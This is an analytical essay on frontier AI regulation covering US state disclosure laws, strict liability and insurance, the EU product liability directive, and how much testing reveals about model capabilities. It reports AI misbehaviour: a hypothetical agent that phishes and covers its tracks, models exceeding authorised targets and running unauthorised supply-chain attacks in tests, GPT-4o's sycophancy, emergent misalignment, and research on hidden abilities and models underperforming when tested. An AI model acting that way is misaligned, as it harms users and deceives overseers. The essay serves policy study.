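MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the three state laws have nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement. OpenAI has endorsed this approach as "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws together form a national standard without an act of Congress.

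In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Congress can override state laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to do this. Kelley (2026) reported on a bipartisan House draft from June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*,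 2026). The Senate negotiators' draft from September went further, with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' midterm victory to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, although it could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees a consensus forming between governments and companies on how to regulate frontier AI, but warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have stopped legislation before.

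A federal law modelled on SB 53 would make regulation more uniform. If it also overrode state laws, it would prevent states from requiring more, so the weaknesses of the disclosure approach would matter more nationally than they do in California.

### Companies that promise little

The main objection to this approach is that a company can comply by promising little. It may set the thresholds in its framework so high that no model will reach them for years, or leave every important decision to its own judgment. It can then follow the framework and publish accurate reports while taking very few precautions.

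A law that requires companies to keep their safety promises may encourage them to promise less. Suppose one company promises 1,000 hours of outside testing before each release and completes 900, while another promises "appropriate" testing and completes 50. The first company could be fined for breaking its framework, although it tested 18 times as much, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next year.

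A promise is also easy to withdraw. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up most of its commitment to halt development, even though SB 53 was already in force. The law requires a developer that weakens its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, but does not require anyone to approve the reasons.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which concluded that "Transparency alone is insufficient". That conclusion is awkward for supporters of SB 53 because Newsom commissioned the report and the legislature cited it in passing the law. The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law does not require due care.

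Supporters can reply that companies' frameworks are public, so journalists, customers, rivals and the company's own staff can compare them. A company that promises much less than its competitors has to defend the difference. The ten required subjects make comparison easier, because a company cannot leave out model security or internal use. A company that withdraws a promise has to do so publicly, when people may be paying attention.

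This pressure depends on how much outsiders can see. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, and the incident reports and internal-use assessments they send to California are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the public will get an annual report that combines and anonymizes information about incidents. Officials will know more than the public, but SB 53 gives them no power to reject a weak framework.

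The supporters' better reply is that disclosure is a first step. In 2025 legislators knew too little to set thresholds for every company, and a badly chosen number in a statute might have lasted for years. They can learn from frameworks and incident reports which promises are practical and which companies make none, and then require the practical ones from every company. Illinois added audits within a year of California's law. But New York went from a bar on dangerous releases to a disclosure law, so the later steps may not follow.

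These duties give people injured by a model no direct remedy. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties under SB 53, and New York's Act states that it creates no private right to sue over violations. Both leave existing duties under other laws in place, so an injured person would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit against the developer.

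## The view that developers should pay for harm whatever they knew

To win a lawsuit, a person harmed by an AI model would usually have to show that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) makes the economic case for holding developers liable whatever they knew. A company that releases a powerful model collects the revenue, while strangers bear much of the risk. Making the company pay for the harm gives it a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. The law doesn't have to specify any tests, and a developer can pay compensation however little it knew about its model.

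### Why negligence claims may fail

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so even a careful user would not notice. Under negligence law, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the thefts, and such a precaution may not have existed. They would also have to show that the developer could reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm.

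Courts tend to ask narrow questions about care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects them to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have released a model it understood so poorly. Courts can find a whole industry's usual practices careless, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out, but the victim still has to show what the developer should have done instead.

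The company also holds most of the evidence, which is why the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden." That is too strong, since American courts can order companies to hand over documents, but few victims can afford experts to interpret them.

A developer could also skip a worthwhile test at little legal risk if the test might not have worked. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the loss is above 50%. Suppose a developer skipped a cheap test that had a 40% chance of revealing a dangerous ability. Even if skipping it was careless, the victim cannot show that the test would probably have prevented the injury. Many elicitation methods are similarly uncertain.

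### What another round of testing is worth

In Shavell's basic model, a company spends *x* on care, and the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h* falls as *x* rises. The best level of care minimizes the total expected cost, *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the company pays for both the care and the harm, so the level of care that costs the company least is also best for society.

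For example, a developer has finished the usual tests on a model and is considering another round, which would cost $3 million. Without it, there is a 2% chance that the model will cause $500 million of harm. The extra round would let the developer find and fix enough problems to cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would drop from $10 million to $2.5 million, so the testing is well worth its price.

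| Rule | Expected cost if the developer stops | Expected cost if it tests further |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $5.5 million |
| Negligence, if the court accepts the usual tests as reasonable care | $0 | $3 million |
| Negligence, if the court would require the extra round | $10 million | $3 million |

A developer under strict liability runs the extra round of tests, whereas under negligence its choice depends on what a court will later consider reasonable. To judge that correctly, the court must work out how much the extra round would have reduced the risk. Shavell points out that once a court applying strict liability has established the cause, it needs to observe only the harm.

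Under strict liability, a developer has a financial reason to stop testing when another round would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent. For example, a developer would stop if another round cost $3 million and reduced the chance of a $500 million harm from 0.5% to 0.1%, because it would prevent only $2 million of expected harm.

The rule also affects whether a company releases a model. If this release would earn $5 million before these costs, a strictly liable developer would hold the model back, but a developer facing only negligence claims would release it. Holding it back could be a mistake if the public would gain far more than the company would earn. Weil proposes that governments subsidise such benefits directly, but they may not.

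A real developer would not know that the risk was 2%. It would have to guess, and if it guessed too low, it would test too little. Strict liability does not supply the missing knowledge, but it makes the developer pay for a bad guess, and the developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else.

Strict liability leads uninsured companies to learn as much about their risks as is worth learning, according to economic work by Shavell and Louis Kaplow that Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. The effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule. A negligence rule can even lead companies to spend too much on information, because a company escapes liability if it finds out what care the law requires and takes it. So the theory does not show that negligence always produces too little testing. The argument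 for strict liability is stronger where courts cannot tell how much testing was enough, which is often true of AI.

Foreseeability still matters somewhat under strict liability. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers are liable for the foreseeable harms that come from the danger of the activity. A court might therefore still ask whether a type of harm was foreseeable, but it would not ask whether the developer could have prevented it.

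### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. People can claim for injuries, for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and for loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

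Article 11(1)(e) gives the manufacturer a defence, known as the development risk defence, if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. The word "objective" makes this defence narrower than it may look to a developer whose model had an unknown capability. It depends on what science could have found, regardless of what the company knew or whether its tests were normal for the industry.

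Suppose an AI agent turns out to be able to override home heating controls and starts a fire. If outside researchers can bring out this ability with prompts and tools that existed at release, the defence should fail. If it appears only with a technique invented two years later, the defence might succeed. But the article also refers to the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to supply updates. A company that still runs the model on its own servers would probably have to take account of the new technique.

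How courts will interpret "could be discovered" is much less certain. A company that makes 300 attempts will probably miss a dangerous behaviour that appears once in 1,000, though 3,000 attempts would probably have revealed it. If courts read the phrase literally, the company must pay, because existing methods could have discovered the defect. If they instead ask how many attempts were reasonable, the defence becomes close to a negligence standard. The literal reading is harsh, though less harsh when the company owes compensation than it would be if the company faced a fine.

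The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

A member state whose law already denies companies the development risk defence may keep that rule if it notifies the European Commission by December 9, 2026. Finland and Luxembourg denied it for all products under the 1985 directive. Any other member state may introduce such a rule later, but only for specific product categories, and the rule must be proportionate and serve the public interest. The state must notify the Commission and wait up to six months. A government could therefore try to remove the defence for general-purpose AI models.

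### American bills

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill to deal with cases like the phishing agent. The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have made developers of the largest models strictly liable for harm to people who were not using the models. Developers would have been liable only if the model did something that would be a tort (a civil wrong) or a crime if a person did it, and the user neither intended it nor could have anticipated it. The Senate version died in June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358*.

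Rhode Island legislators tried again with *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), which covers AI systems of any size and protects users too. FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* lists no action on the bill after its referral to the House Judiciary Committee in February. Neither version covers harm that the user intended, so a terrorist's victims could not use it to sue the developer. The 2026 text also gives the developer an "absolute defense", even against claims under existing law, if the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, which could defeat a negligence claim that a victim could win today.

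U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would treat "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design and make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects even if they "exercised all possible care". But a claimant who challenges the design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced "foreseeable risks". Courts might apply that test to strict liability claims too, because the bill does not define a "defective condition". PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee.

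In October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for such rules conflicts with the position of much of his party and the White House. Later that month, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). None of these federal proposals had become law by early December.

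The Future of Life Institute offers state legislatures a stricter text, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design", or use contracts to pass the cost to its business customers. But for models that people can download, the developer would be liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. Liability would therefore depend on foresight for the models whose use developers know least about.

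Illinois SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, takes the opposite approach. Developers would not be liable for harm on a similar scale, even if a model helped someone create a biological weapon. The bill also sets requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. It was still before the state Senate in April, according to PPC Land. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had warned against protecting companies from lawsuits in return for light duties of this kind, because companies would have much less reason to take any precaution the law didn't list.

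### Harm that no company can pay for

A developer worth $50 billion can pay at most 5% of a $1 trillion loss. Once the damage from a disaster exceeds everything the company owns, the company pays nothing more for any further harm, so ordinary damages give it the least incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

Weil's solution is to impose punitive damages after near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Compensation would come to $10 million. If a jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

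Even this award may be too small. If deploying the system had only a 10% chance of leading to a near miss and a successful lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a risk valued at $2 billion. Near misses also have to be common for punitive damages to cover the largest harms. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with 10 near misses they could cover only 10 times that loss. American courts would also have to change their rules, because they normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and resist awards that are many times the compensatory damages.

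A jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury can at least learn from how the system failed. This is true, but one failure provides little evidence about the probability of a much larger one. If the jury estimated 0.02% instead, the award would be $1.8 billion lower.

### Whether insurers can price the risk

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Developers would then pay for risk from the day of release, and an insurer with its own money at stake would examine their safety work. A company that could neither buy cover nor set aside enough capital could not deploy its model. This is close to requiring developers to show that a model is safe, except that they would have to convince an insurer instead of a regulator.

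Insurers have no record of losses from a new model's unknown capabilities, and Weil accepts that they will need better evaluation methods. Sharkey and Abraham (2025) are more optimistic in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, because the insurance market has adapted to new forms of liability before. That history is more reassuring about ordinary injuries than about a disaster that could bankrupt insurers as well as developers.

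Some supporters of strict liability would therefore limit it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with the developer alone responsible. The usual precedent is nuclear power, where the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory insurance with a cap on what operators have to pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that clear liability and compulsory insurance can direct money towards modelling risks and designing safer systems.

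Weil rejects a liability cap for AI, arguing that developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, whereas engineers know how to make nuclear reactors safe. A cap weakens deterrence only for losses between the cap and the most the company could pay. The public bears any loss beyond that amount with or without a cap.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company may prefer not to investigate a risk if it can buy insurance without knowing how large the risk is, because it might learn that its activity is dangerous and expensive to insure. An insurer could require tests before offering cover, if it knows which tests to ask for.

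Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would duplicate insurance people already have and might raise their insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth. This is a good reason not to apply strict liability to every minor injury, but it is less persuasive for catastrophes, which ordinary policies may not cover.

### Proving which model caused the harm

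Even under strict liability, a victim must prove that a particular model caused the harm. Weil and Arnold expect this to be possible in most cases, and it should be easiest when the developer runs the model and keeps records of its use. Proof is harder when a criminal has used several downloaded models. If each of three models is equally likely to have provided the crucial help, each has a 33% chance of being the cause, and under the 50% rule no developer pays. Legislators could instead make each developer pay for a third of the damage.

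Some contributions to harm are too indirect for such a rule to cover. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a powerful model and helps its competitors catch up. If another company then hurries to stay ahead and releases a dangerous system, people harmed by it could sue that company, but not the one that published the model.

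## How much testing can reveal about a model's capabilities

A developer needs some idea of what another round of tests might reveal to judge whether it is worth paying for. Whether a strict duty to test is fair also depends on how much further testing would reveal. A developer that misses a hidden ability has usually done too little if more effort would uncover most such abilities, but if most would stay hidden however much it spent, the duty would mainly penalize developers for bad luck.

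Researchers can study how much testing reveals about a model's capabilities by testing one model in several ways and comparing the results. Their experiments suggest that developers can learn much of what they don't know about a model by putting more effort into testing, often for less money than one might expect. Extra effort helps much less with rare failures and with abilities that exceed those of human experts.

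### What tools and prompts add after training

Companies keep finding ways to improve the performance of models they have already trained. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) analysed fourteen such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each one, they estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the technique raises a model's score as much as training it with five times the computing power would have.

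One model in the survey, Toolformer, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of the computing used for its original training.

Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and many exceeded 20. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. GPT-4's training used an estimated $50 million of computing, so 0.01% would be $5,000. Asking a model to think step by step required no fine-tuning and had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much computing.

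These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps mainly with arithmetic. But the low costs matter for a legal duty, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to try the techniques of this kind that it knows about.

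Developers cannot test a model with techniques that nobody has thought of yet. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and researchers showed the value of step-by-step prompting in 2022, so even thorough testing in 2020 would have missed any capabilities that such prompting added. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures before a model reaches the level known to be dangerous. The safety margin in the EU's code of practice serves the same purpose.

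### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

To measure how much testers miss, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid some of a model's abilities. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the abilities without the password, and compared the results with each model's performance when given the password.

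Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on examples from one subject also tended to unlock other subjects, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

Poor examples, taken from a weaker model's answers, were less useful. Scores rose but often stayed well below the true level, however many examples the researchers added. They pointed out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for weapons and hacking skills, in which the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

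A tester without good examples can still have the model attempt problems and reward its correct answers. This method recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It worked less well on mathematics, where the model's visible answers were so bad that there was little to reward.

A tester needs either someone who can demonstrate the task, or a model that sometimes succeeds and someone who can recognise success. For ordinary coding, both are easy to find. But if a model could design a pathogen by a route that no biologist has considered, nobody could write the demonstration, and a laboratory might need months to check the model's answer. Greenblatt and colleagues expected fine-tuning to become less reliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task.

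Hiding an ability behind a password is artificial, and may be easier to undo than whatever hides abilities in ordinary models. In a toy experiment, models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as models that learned to hide it afterwards, though the number was still small. The experiments did not test what a model might gain from tools.

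### Scores that rise with the computing budget

More recent work has examined how models perform when testers let them work for longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular gave models hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than testers usually allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

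A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A developer could therefore run 100 tasks ten times each for roughly $10,000, so cost is a weak reason for a company to stop at 2 million tokens. But each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by only about the same amount, and ten more doublings would raise the cost of the same tests to about $10 million.

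A low cap on the token budget can also make models look less capable than they are. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the computing a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a cap excludes the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures and might have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

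AISI also estimated the longest hacking task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model could complete with at least an 80% chance of success. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. A regulator with a threshold of one working day would have reached opposite conclusions about the same models depending on the token limit.

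AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated corporate network and a simulated industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget requires no technical skill, so a criminal can do it as easily as a tester.

Extra computing doesn't raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. A developer might therefore find the limit of a model's ability to give biological advice sooner than the limit of its ability to hack, although an attacker with a laboratory could supply feedback that the test lacked.

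*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's score may stop rising with more computing either because the model has reached its limit or because the test gives it no way to use the extra computing. A score that is still rising when the test ends is easier to interpret, because the tester knows it is only a lower bound.

### Two scores for one model

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the budget does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model must work out by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard test software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar gap for a Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.

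| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, tested by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the first row. The standard software of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories instead. The score nearly tripled, and the model needed only a sixth as much output. The original test had therefore understated how well the model could play.

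A poor set-up can make a model seem much less capable than it is, as tests of GPT-6 Astra showed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard software and were at least 96.7% with the adapted software. The best adapted run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run about $26,000, so changing the software revealed more about the model's capabilities than spending more on the standard set-up.

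ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports the figure from the standard set-up to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. It also reports the figure from the adapted one to show how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

The higher figure is the right one for a duty to know a model's capabilities, because OpenAI recommends the better settings to its customers and anyone who wants to misuse the model can use them too. The 70.3% is a true lower bound, but it is less informative. The standard figure is more useful for a rule that compares models, such as the exemption in the EU's code for those no stronger than a "safe reference model". Even then, it could mislead if the new model gains more from its own software than the reference model gains from its own.

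When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it advertised a benchmark score of 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. That may be a fair objection to a claim of general intelligence, but it matters less for safety, because an attacker uses the model together with the software built around it.

A company has less reason to look for a model's best settings when a high score would mean stricter safeguards than when it wants to show off the model. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results because they puzzled its staff, who had seen the model do well at other games. A poor result on a test of weapons-related capabilities could come as a relief, and the company might not look for a fault in the software.

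### Tests that models have outgrown

Testers can rule out a dangerous ability most convincingly when the model fails at something easier. A model that cannot find a simple security flaw is very unlikely to break into a well-defended bank. Testers can't make this argument once a model passes the easy tests, and recent models pass many of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Even a perfect score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because it doesn't show how much harder the questions could have been before the model failed.

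METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had trouble estimating the time horizons of the strongest ones. A time horizon is usually the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In a January note, METR (2026) warned that its error bars had historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction and were wider for current models such as Claude Opus 4.5. The note's author had "no idea" whether Claude's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR (2026) explained in a progress report the next month that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. There were therefore few longer tasks on which to test a stronger model.

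The estimates also depend on statistical choices. In March, METR (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives to its method would lower its recent estimates for 50% success but would often raise those for 80% success. Horizons vary even more between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. A developer that knows how well its model writes software therefore knows much less about what the model can do in other kinds of work.

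Developers now admit more doubt in their own safety reports. Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 could help with weapons, and OpenAI was at first unsure about Astra's hacking ability. Further tests settled the question about Astra because they showed it had the ability, but the doubt would have remained if they had found nothing.

Developers can build harder tests, and computing may not be the main expense. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week takes a model billions of tokens. If 50 million tokens cost about $10, a billion would cost about $200. Paying skilled people to spend a week on the same task to measure its difficulty could easily cost more.

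### Failures too rare for tests to catch

So far the question has been whether a model can do something at all. Some dangers come from things it does very rarely, such as giving weapons advice it has learned to refuse. Finding these behaviors depends as much on the number of tests as on their quality.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence when no test fails.

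After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million similar uses would produce about 30,000 failures. There may be none, but the tests cannot show that. To lower that limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure. These would cost $3 million at one cent each, or $3 billion at $10 each, the average price of AISI's long hacking runs.

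The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of 50 basic requests may provide little more evidence than 50 tests, and 50 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%.

A reported failure rate of zero does not show that a model never fails. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement is large, but how high the true rate could still be depends on the number of cases tested. For example, no failures in 100 cases would be consistent with a true rate of 3%.

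Test results also depend on the situation in which the model is tested. On September 28, 2026, AISI announced that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI's result and the developer's own can both be correct, because the two tests put the model in different situations. A developer that relied only on its own test would have judged the model too favourably.

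### Forecasting from small tests

Tests can give developers more information than a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually look harmless in a single test, but that one answer is useful for forecasting.

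They then looked at the most dangerous queries in a sample. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, the logarithm of *Q*(*n*) roughly follows a power law:

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *C* and *k* come from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer with probability 10^−4, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10^−3. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.7 at 100,000. The forecast probability for the worst query in 100,000 is therefore about 2%, far higher than for any query in the test.

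Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very poor.

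The method could warn a developer about a failure before anyone has seen it. But it assumes people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test, and attackers change their questions when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues also checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while going from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses is a factor of 10,000. They expected the pattern to continue at such scales but did not test this.

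*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related approach to calculate the chance that at least one query exceeds a chosen level of risk. If a share *F* of queries falls at or below that level, the chance over *n* queries is 1 − *F*^*n*. If one query in a million exceeds it, the chance over a million queries is 63%. This calculation also requires a sample of the queries people will send. A developer can collect queries from past use, but not from uses that nobody has invented yet.

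### How much of the ignorance is curable

All these methods work best if a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. A model may detect that it is being tested and act differently, or underperform on purpose, and a larger testing budget would not necessarily reveal this.

On balance, the evidence favours those who want the law to require the best available process. A developer that caps its testing budget too low, uses software that makes its model forget, or skips fine-tuning could have learned more, often for a tiny fraction of what it spent on training. But critics of model duties are right that some things would remain unknown however much a developer spent. A developer cannot use a technique that nobody has invented, and testing cannot guarantee that a failure will never occur.

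Finding the capabilities that testing can reveal also takes more work each year. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, so scores from tests with a fixed computing budget tend to fall further below what the models can do. A developer that runs last year's tests on this year's model with the same budget will probably miss more than it did last year.

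## Whether risks and downstream uses can be foreseen

A larger testing budget does not help with a danger nobody thought to test for. Developers therefore also need to predict what might go wrong and how other people will use a model. Recent cases suggest that developers could have predicted, at least in general terms, many of the failures that surprised them. Predicting uses is harder, and how much a developer can learn about them afterwards depends on how it releases the model.

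### Failures that tests before release missed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic model. The model did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their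 work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI had therefore foreseen this risk and failed to test for it. A duty to test for foreseeable risks would have been fair here and easy to meet. The early users' approval was weak evidence, since people tend to like flattery. OpenAI suspects it made the problem worse by training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

It was harder to predict that many people would start asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery can do far more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than to someone polishing a job application. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

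An experiment with insecure code revealed a risk that nobody could have listed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave dangerous advice or expressed views such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it.

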